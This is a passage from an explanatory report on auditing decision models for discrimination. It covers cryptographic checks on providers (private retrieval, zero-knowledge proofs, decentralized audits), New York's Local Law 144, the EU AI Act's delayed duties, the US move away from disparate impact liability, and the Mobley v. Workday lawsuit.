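Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this safeguard can fully verify the interface only when public data are good enough for the auditor to do the whole audit without the interface. An auditor who needs the interface for information that the public cannot see therefore cannot fully verify it. When the two sources have no useful relationship, comparing them cannot reveal any alteration. In many cases between these extremes, public data are too imprecise to check each answer but good enough to show whether the platform breaks the rule.

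The comparison assumes that the public data are genuine. Auditors also need software built for each website, and platforms limit how quickly auditors can collect data. The comparison suits a video platform better than a bank, because a bank does not publish its loan decisions. A bank's auditor would have to gather decisions from applicants or send in testers.

### Hiding the auditor's questions

Godinot and colleagues propose letting the provider see a large pool of questions without learning which ones the auditor will use. The provider answers every question in the pool and sends the auditor a digital fingerprint of the answers, so that the provider can't change them later. The auditor then picks a random sample and retrieves only those answers, using a technique called private information retrieval.

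If a provider holds 1,000 numbered answers, an auditor can read number 417 by sending the provider 1,000 encrypted numbers, all of them 0 except the 417th, which is 1. The provider multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results, without being able to decrypt any of them. Every answer except number 417 is multiplied by 0, so the total is an encrypted copy of answer 417, which only the auditor can decrypt.

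A dishonest provider would therefore have to make the whole pool look fair, not just the sample. To detect this, the auditor includes check questions whose real answers it already knows, for instance from using the provider's public service. If 5 per cent of the answers in the pool are false and the auditor has 20 check questions that the provider cannot recognise, the auditor has a 64 per cent chance of catching at least one false answer. If 10 per cent are false, the chance is 88 per cent.

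The share of false answers matters more here than their number. Hiding the same gap in a pool five times as large as the sample takes about five times as many false answers, which alone would not change their share. The provider needs a larger share because it does not know which sample the auditor will draw and has to leave a margin for an unlucky one. The paper proves how many false answers are enough to pass with a given probability, but not that a provider with fewer would always fail.

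Godinot and colleagues calculated the chance of detection for models trained on credit card, COMPAS and hate speech data, assuming each provider wanted to hide half of its disparity. Hiding the questions often roughly doubled this chance. The chance remained very small for the hate speech data, even with 50 check questions, because the smallest group made up 8 per cent of the pool and the disparity was below one percentage point.

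The method takes little computing. Retrieving an answer takes about a thousandth of a second from a file big enough for a million yes-or-no answers, and under four seconds from an eight-gigabyte file. The provider does not have to change its model, but it must answer many more questions than the auditor will use. The method also depends on a pool that resembles the real applicants, and on a regulator with the legal power to make the provider take part.

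### Using questions from many organisations

An audit can also use cases that arise in ordinary work. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* describes a method in which organisations such as hospitals and employers each query a language model with their own records. The method assumes that the provider cannot tell these queries from normal use. Each organisation keeps its records private and shares only four numbers: for each of two groups, how many people it asked about and how many of them received the favourable answer.

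Adding up all the auditors' counts gives the same gap as if one auditor had asked all the questions. Each auditor's separate estimate is much less reliable, because each sees an unusual mix of people. The researchers tested this with 20 simulated auditors and a model that flagged toxic comments. When the auditors' data differed the most, the middle 90 per cent of their estimates spanned 1.81 on a scale from −1 to 1.

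An organisation could also submit false counts on the provider's behalf. In one test, the model's flagging rates for comments about Christians and Muslims differed by 23 percentage points, but two dishonest participants out of 22 could make the gap look acceptable. The method therefore spreads the audit over many rounds, fixes the number of queries per round, and gives less weight to participants whose reports are inconsistent with their own earlier ones. Comparing participants with each other would be riskier, because an honest hospital with unusual patients could look dishonest.

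When 23 per cent of participants were dishonest, the method's estimate of the gap was off by two to five points, while standard methods of excluding outliers were off by up to 26. Even with 49 per cent dishonest, models with large or moderate gaps never passed. The method did less well when the true gap was small, because a slight error could change the verdict. It also assumes that someone has approved every participant, that dishonest participants do not coordinate, and that the honest participants' combined records represent the people the model serves.

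### Proving that the audited model is the one in use

A provider can use cryptography to prove that its later decisions come from the model that passed the audit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The provider first makes a "commitment" to its model, a code that reveals nothing about the weights but that the provider cannot later match to a different model. It then gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model passes a test but reveals nothing else about it. After that, the provider can attach to each decision a proof that the same model made it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) gives the example of a lender that proves to an auditor, without disclosing the weights, that its credit scores come from the approved model and data.

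Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-SR117*, tested a proof of fairness on real data by proving the size of a lending model's demographic parity gap on 32,768 US mortgage applications from 2022. The calculation failed when they added up more than a few thousand applications at once, so they split the applications into 32 batches and produced a separate proof for each. Each proof took less than four seconds to produce, and all 32 took about two minutes. The proved gap was within 0.3 percentage points of the gap in the full set of test data.

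The demonstration left out some of the safeguards that Uddin and colleagues propose. They did not build a separate commitment to the model's weights, or a way to prove that the bank had used unpredictable random numbers to draw the sample. Without that proof, a bank might be able to choose applications that suit it. The software also could not handle gradient-boosted trees, the type of model Rotterdam used.

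A valid proof can still give a misleading picture of the applicants. Uddin and colleagues had to clean the mortgage data after they found that their software had read a special code as an ordinary number, which distorted the measured gap. A proof about the model also does not cover how staff use its scores, which was part of the problem at DUO.

The test data must also be new to the provider. In one experiment by Luck and colleagues, a model was more than 99 per cent accurate on the audit data but less than 30 per cent accurate on new data from the same source. The cryptography had worked correctly, but the provider had known the audit data in advance. Six of the nine published methods they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable to this problem. Luck and colleagues propose a procedure in which the test data are independent of both the model and its training data, and prove that any model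 that passes will also have the certified property, within a small margin of error, among new people from the same population. The auditor therefore has to keep collecting new data and cannot rely on a public dataset or reuse an old test.

Trusted hardware is a faster alternative. The provider runs the audit inside a protected part of a processor, and the manufacturer's system confirms which program is running there. Uddin and colleagues say this is almost as fast as ordinary computing and easier to set up than zero-knowledge proofs. But the auditor has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have found security flaws in such hardware.

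## Audits that laws require and what compliance has shown

Most of the safeguards in the previous section need the provider's cooperation, which a law can require. Laws against discrimination by models differ in what they require to be examined.

| | What someone has to examine | Who examines it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A hiring tool's selection rates by sex and race | An independent auditor, every year | In force since July 2023 |
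| EU AI Act | Training and test data, for possible bias | The provider, with authorities able to check | Applies to hiring and credit models from December 2027 |
| US disparate impact law | A practice's effects, its justification and the alternatives | The two sides in a lawsuit | In force for employment and housing, but federal agencies have stopped supporting it |

### What New York City's law measures

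New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must have the tool independently audited for bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates that they use it, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool. A vendor can commission one audit for several clients, but each employer remains responsible for making sure an audit is done.

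Under the city's 2023 rules, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool scores people instead of accepting or rejecting them, the auditor counts everyone above the median score as selected.

The median score may be far from the cut-off an employer uses. Suppose a tool scores 500 applicants from each of two groups, and 260 from Group A and 240 from Group B score above the median. The published impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 70 highest scorers, and 50 of them are from Group A and 20 from Group B, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.40. The audit would be correct but would give little information about who gets an interview.

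Auditors normally use records of real applicants. They can pool records from several employers, but an employer can rely on the pooled audit only if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. An employer with 200 of the 20,000 applicants in a pooled audit would hardly affect the result, even if its own figures were very unequal. Pooling hid the disparities in dozens of Pymetrics positions. If there are too few records for a statistically sound audit, the auditor can use test data instead, but must explain why and where the test data came from. Cen and Alur add that the auditor can leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, if the published results disclose this.

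The auditor can also leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Because the threshold is a share of the data, a group of 900 could be left out of a pool of 50,000 applicants, although that is more than twice the number needed to detect a difference between selection rates of 50 and 40 per cent. The published summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

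The law does not cover age or disability, and it does not require error rates or evidence that the tool picks good workers. It sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. Cen and Alur note that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the model, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

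Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, collected audits done under the law and built software to automate them. They say other cities should fix several problems before copying the law, including its data requirements, the reliability of the data and the range of demographic groups covered. Their company sells such audits and would benefit from more demanding rules, but the problems they list match those in the rules themselves.

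### Few employers publish an audit

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3 per cent).

The researchers could not tell how many of the employers for which they found no audit had broken the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters read the résumé as well as the score can decide that the law does not apply, and outsiders cannot check that decision. The researchers call this "null compliance", because the absence of an audit shows neither compliance nor a breach.

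Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8, but that may reflect which employers publish. Suppose 150 employers use tools that would pass an audit and 50 use tools that would fail. If 10 per cent of the first group publish but only 2 per cent of the second, 15 of the 16 published audits, or about 94 per cent, would be passes, compared with 75 per cent if every employer published.

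For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed auditors and others working under the law. They concluded that lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Interviews cannot show how common each problem is, but they help explain why so few audits appeared.

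### Enforcement in New York

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches that the department had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These possible breaches concern the duties to audit, publish and notify, so they do not show how many of the tools were biased.

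The department received only two complaints in two years, and staff correctly directed only three of the Comptroller's 12 test calls, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Few complaints would be expected even if breaches were common, because applicants often do not know that an employer has used AI to screen them (Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). Employers that break the law by not telling applicants about the AI are therefore the least likely to attract a complaint.

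The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them. Law firms and sellers of compliance products have predicted much tougher enforcement in 2026, but they profit when employers worry about it. The department's promise to improve is also weaker evidence of tougher enforcement than a record of investigations and penalties.

### What the EU AI Act makes providers examine

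The EU's AI Act puts more emphasis on how a system is built. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. According to National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education and credit assessment. Article 10 requires their providers to examine training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm fundamental rights, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

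Training data cannot show how the finished model treats people, but the Act also requires the provider to document its tests, including measures of potentially discriminatory impacts. Unlike New York's rules, it does not prescribe a particular ratio, and the provider does not have to publish the results.

Measuring bias by ethnic origin requires data on people's ethnic origin, which EU privacy law treats as especially sensitive, along with data on health and religion. The original AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act with a new Article 4a, which extends this permission to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI models.

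To use this permission, the organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. It must keep the sensitive data secure, must not let other parties access them, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties could make it hard to use an outside auditor. The permission might not have helped DUO, because totals from the national statistics office were enough to reveal the bias in its student-grant checks.

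### How European authorities would investigate

Suppose a national equality body suspects that a bank's lending model discriminates. Under the Act, the investigation could go through these steps:

1. The equality body asks the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, for the documents it needs. For a bank, this is normally the financial supervisor. The authority must get them from the bank or the model's provider if necessary.
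2. If the documents do not settle whether the model has infringed people's rights, the equality body can ask the authority to organise technical tests. According to *Article 77*, the authority must do so within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely.
3. The market surveillance authority can also demand full access to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and test data.
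4. The authority can see the source code only if it is necessary for assessing whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. The European Commission's *Article 74* makes clear that both conditions must hold.

Under the 2026 amendments, equality bodies start by sending their requests to the market surveillance authority, but they can still ask a company directly if another law gives them that power.

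Having authorities examine source code last fits the evidence that reading code reveals little about a model's effects. But it could delay some discoveries, because an authority relying on documents might read about a bias check like Rotterdam's without learning that nobody had run it. The provisions on data and source code don't mention weights, so it is unclear whether an authority could demand them for internal tests like those researchers have run on language models.

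### The delay until 2027

There is no record yet of how well these duties work. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 because technical standards were late and some countries had not set up the necessary authorities. The amended Act applies the high-risk rules from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The EU did not postpone the articles that let authorities request documents and tests, but authorities will have little use for them until systems count as high-risk.

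Many models will be exempt for longer, because the high-risk rules apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The provider can keep selling the same type and model to new customers. A company could argue that retraining a hiring model on new data leaves its design unchanged, although experiments show that retraining alone can alter a disparity. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

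### The US retreat from disparate impact

Federal policy in the United States has moved away from judging practices by their effects. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The order directed agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and to review the regulations that supported them.

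An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the consequences differ by area.

| Area | Federal change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The agency that handles job discrimination complaints told staff to close those based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. The Justice Department called the hiring guidelines unlawful in June 2026. | The Civil Rights Act still lets workers sue over disparate impact. |
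| Credit | Regulators removed the effects test from 21 July 2026. | Claims remain possible for many mortgages and under some state laws. |
| Housing | The housing department proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate impact rule. | The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims. |

Someone who suspects that a hiring model is biased can therefore still sue, but will probably have to gather evidence without a federal investigation. This is a serious obstacle because a rejected applicant knows only their own result, while an agency can demand records on every applicant.

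Colorado's AI act, as first enacted in 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by models used in important decisions. Developers had to document their training data and how they had tested for bias, and companies using the models had to assess the models' impact every year. The act therefore required evidence about both how models were built and what effects they had, but it let companies choose their tests. In 2025, lawmakers could not agree on a rewrite and postponed the act's start from February to June 2026.

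### Mobley v. Workday

In the leading US lawsuit over AI hiring tools, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after being turned down for more than 100 jobs at employers that used its tools. Some rejections came within hours, as the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 reported in 2026. Mobley's résumé names Morehouse College, which his lawyers say could have signalled his race. Karvonen and Marks found that some language models treat that college as a sign of race, though in their tests it helped applicants. Their results do not show how Workday's tools respond to it.

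The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the disparate impact claims continue. Workday argued that it was not the applicants' employer, but according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*, the court accepted that it could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. If that view prevails, a vendor could not avoid a discrimination claim by leaving the final decision to its clients.

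In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join together in an age discrimination claim against Workday. Workday had objected that its tools might affect applicants differently at each employer. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Lin thought the main issue was whether the system has a disparate impact on people over 40, which evidence common to all of them could establish. She allowed Workday to challenge this later with evidence.

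Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts outside California have taken that view. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

### What the evidence in the case can show

In September 2026 the applicants asked to bring their claims as a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. They allege that Workday trains its tools on employers' existing workforces, which could make a tool favour people who resemble current staff. Workday denies this. Development records could help settle the dispute over training but would not show how large any resulting disparity was.

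Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings Workday made in reply on 10 November. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of them. It describes three features, built by two companies and trained on different data, which each employer can switch on and configure. It also says that the applicants' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections and did not analyse age, because the data Workday had handed over did not include it.

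The missing data are a serious problem for the applicants. They might be able to estimate age from graduation dates on résumés, but the estimates would have errors like those in guesses about race. New York's audits would not help, because they do not cover age.

Workday also points out that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect. The applicants joined the lawsuit because they were unsuccessful, so they would report rejections from both kinds of employer even if the features made rejection much more likely. To test Workday's claim, an expert would have to compare outcomes for all applicants, for example before and after employers switched a feature on.

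The applicants cannot rely on rejections alone, because most people would be unsuccessful under a fair system too. The applicants cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. The judge will hear arguments on 9 March 2027 about whether the group claims can continue.

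### Arguments over liability for effects

Opponents of disparate impact liability object that unequal results do not prove unequal treatment. The 2025 executive order argues that such liability creates an almost insurmountable presumption of discrimination and pushes businesses to balance their results by race. This concern has some merit for automated decisions. A vendor that screens applicants for thousands of jobs will produce some large disparities by chance, and might find it cheaper to adjust its results than to show in court that each tool predicts job performance. After *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a company also has reason to fear a disparate treatment claim if it changes a model because of its racial results.

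But a disparity alone does not decide a disparate impact case, because the employer can still justify its practice. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on how hard and expensive it is to justify a model that does predict performance. Employers have little reason to use quotas if judges and regulators readily accept good evidence, but the executive order's description is more accurate if they accept almost none.

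Supporters of liability for discriminatory effects argue that a rule based on intent would miss much of the harm that models cause, such as when a health model underestimated Black patients' needs. The judge in Mobley's case had already rejected his claim of intentional discrimination, so his federal claims would have failed without liability for effects.

Liability also gives companies conflicting incentives. A company that may be liable for its model's effects has a reason to test the model and look for a better one, but it also has a reason not to collect data on age or race, because the test results could become evidence against it. New York's employers face a similar choice when they decide whether their tools need a public audit. Cen and Alur's point about presumptions implies that a company that benefits from missing data will tend to keep less data. A court or legislature could change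 that by requiring companies to keep the data needed for an audit, or by making a company without that data show that its model is fair.
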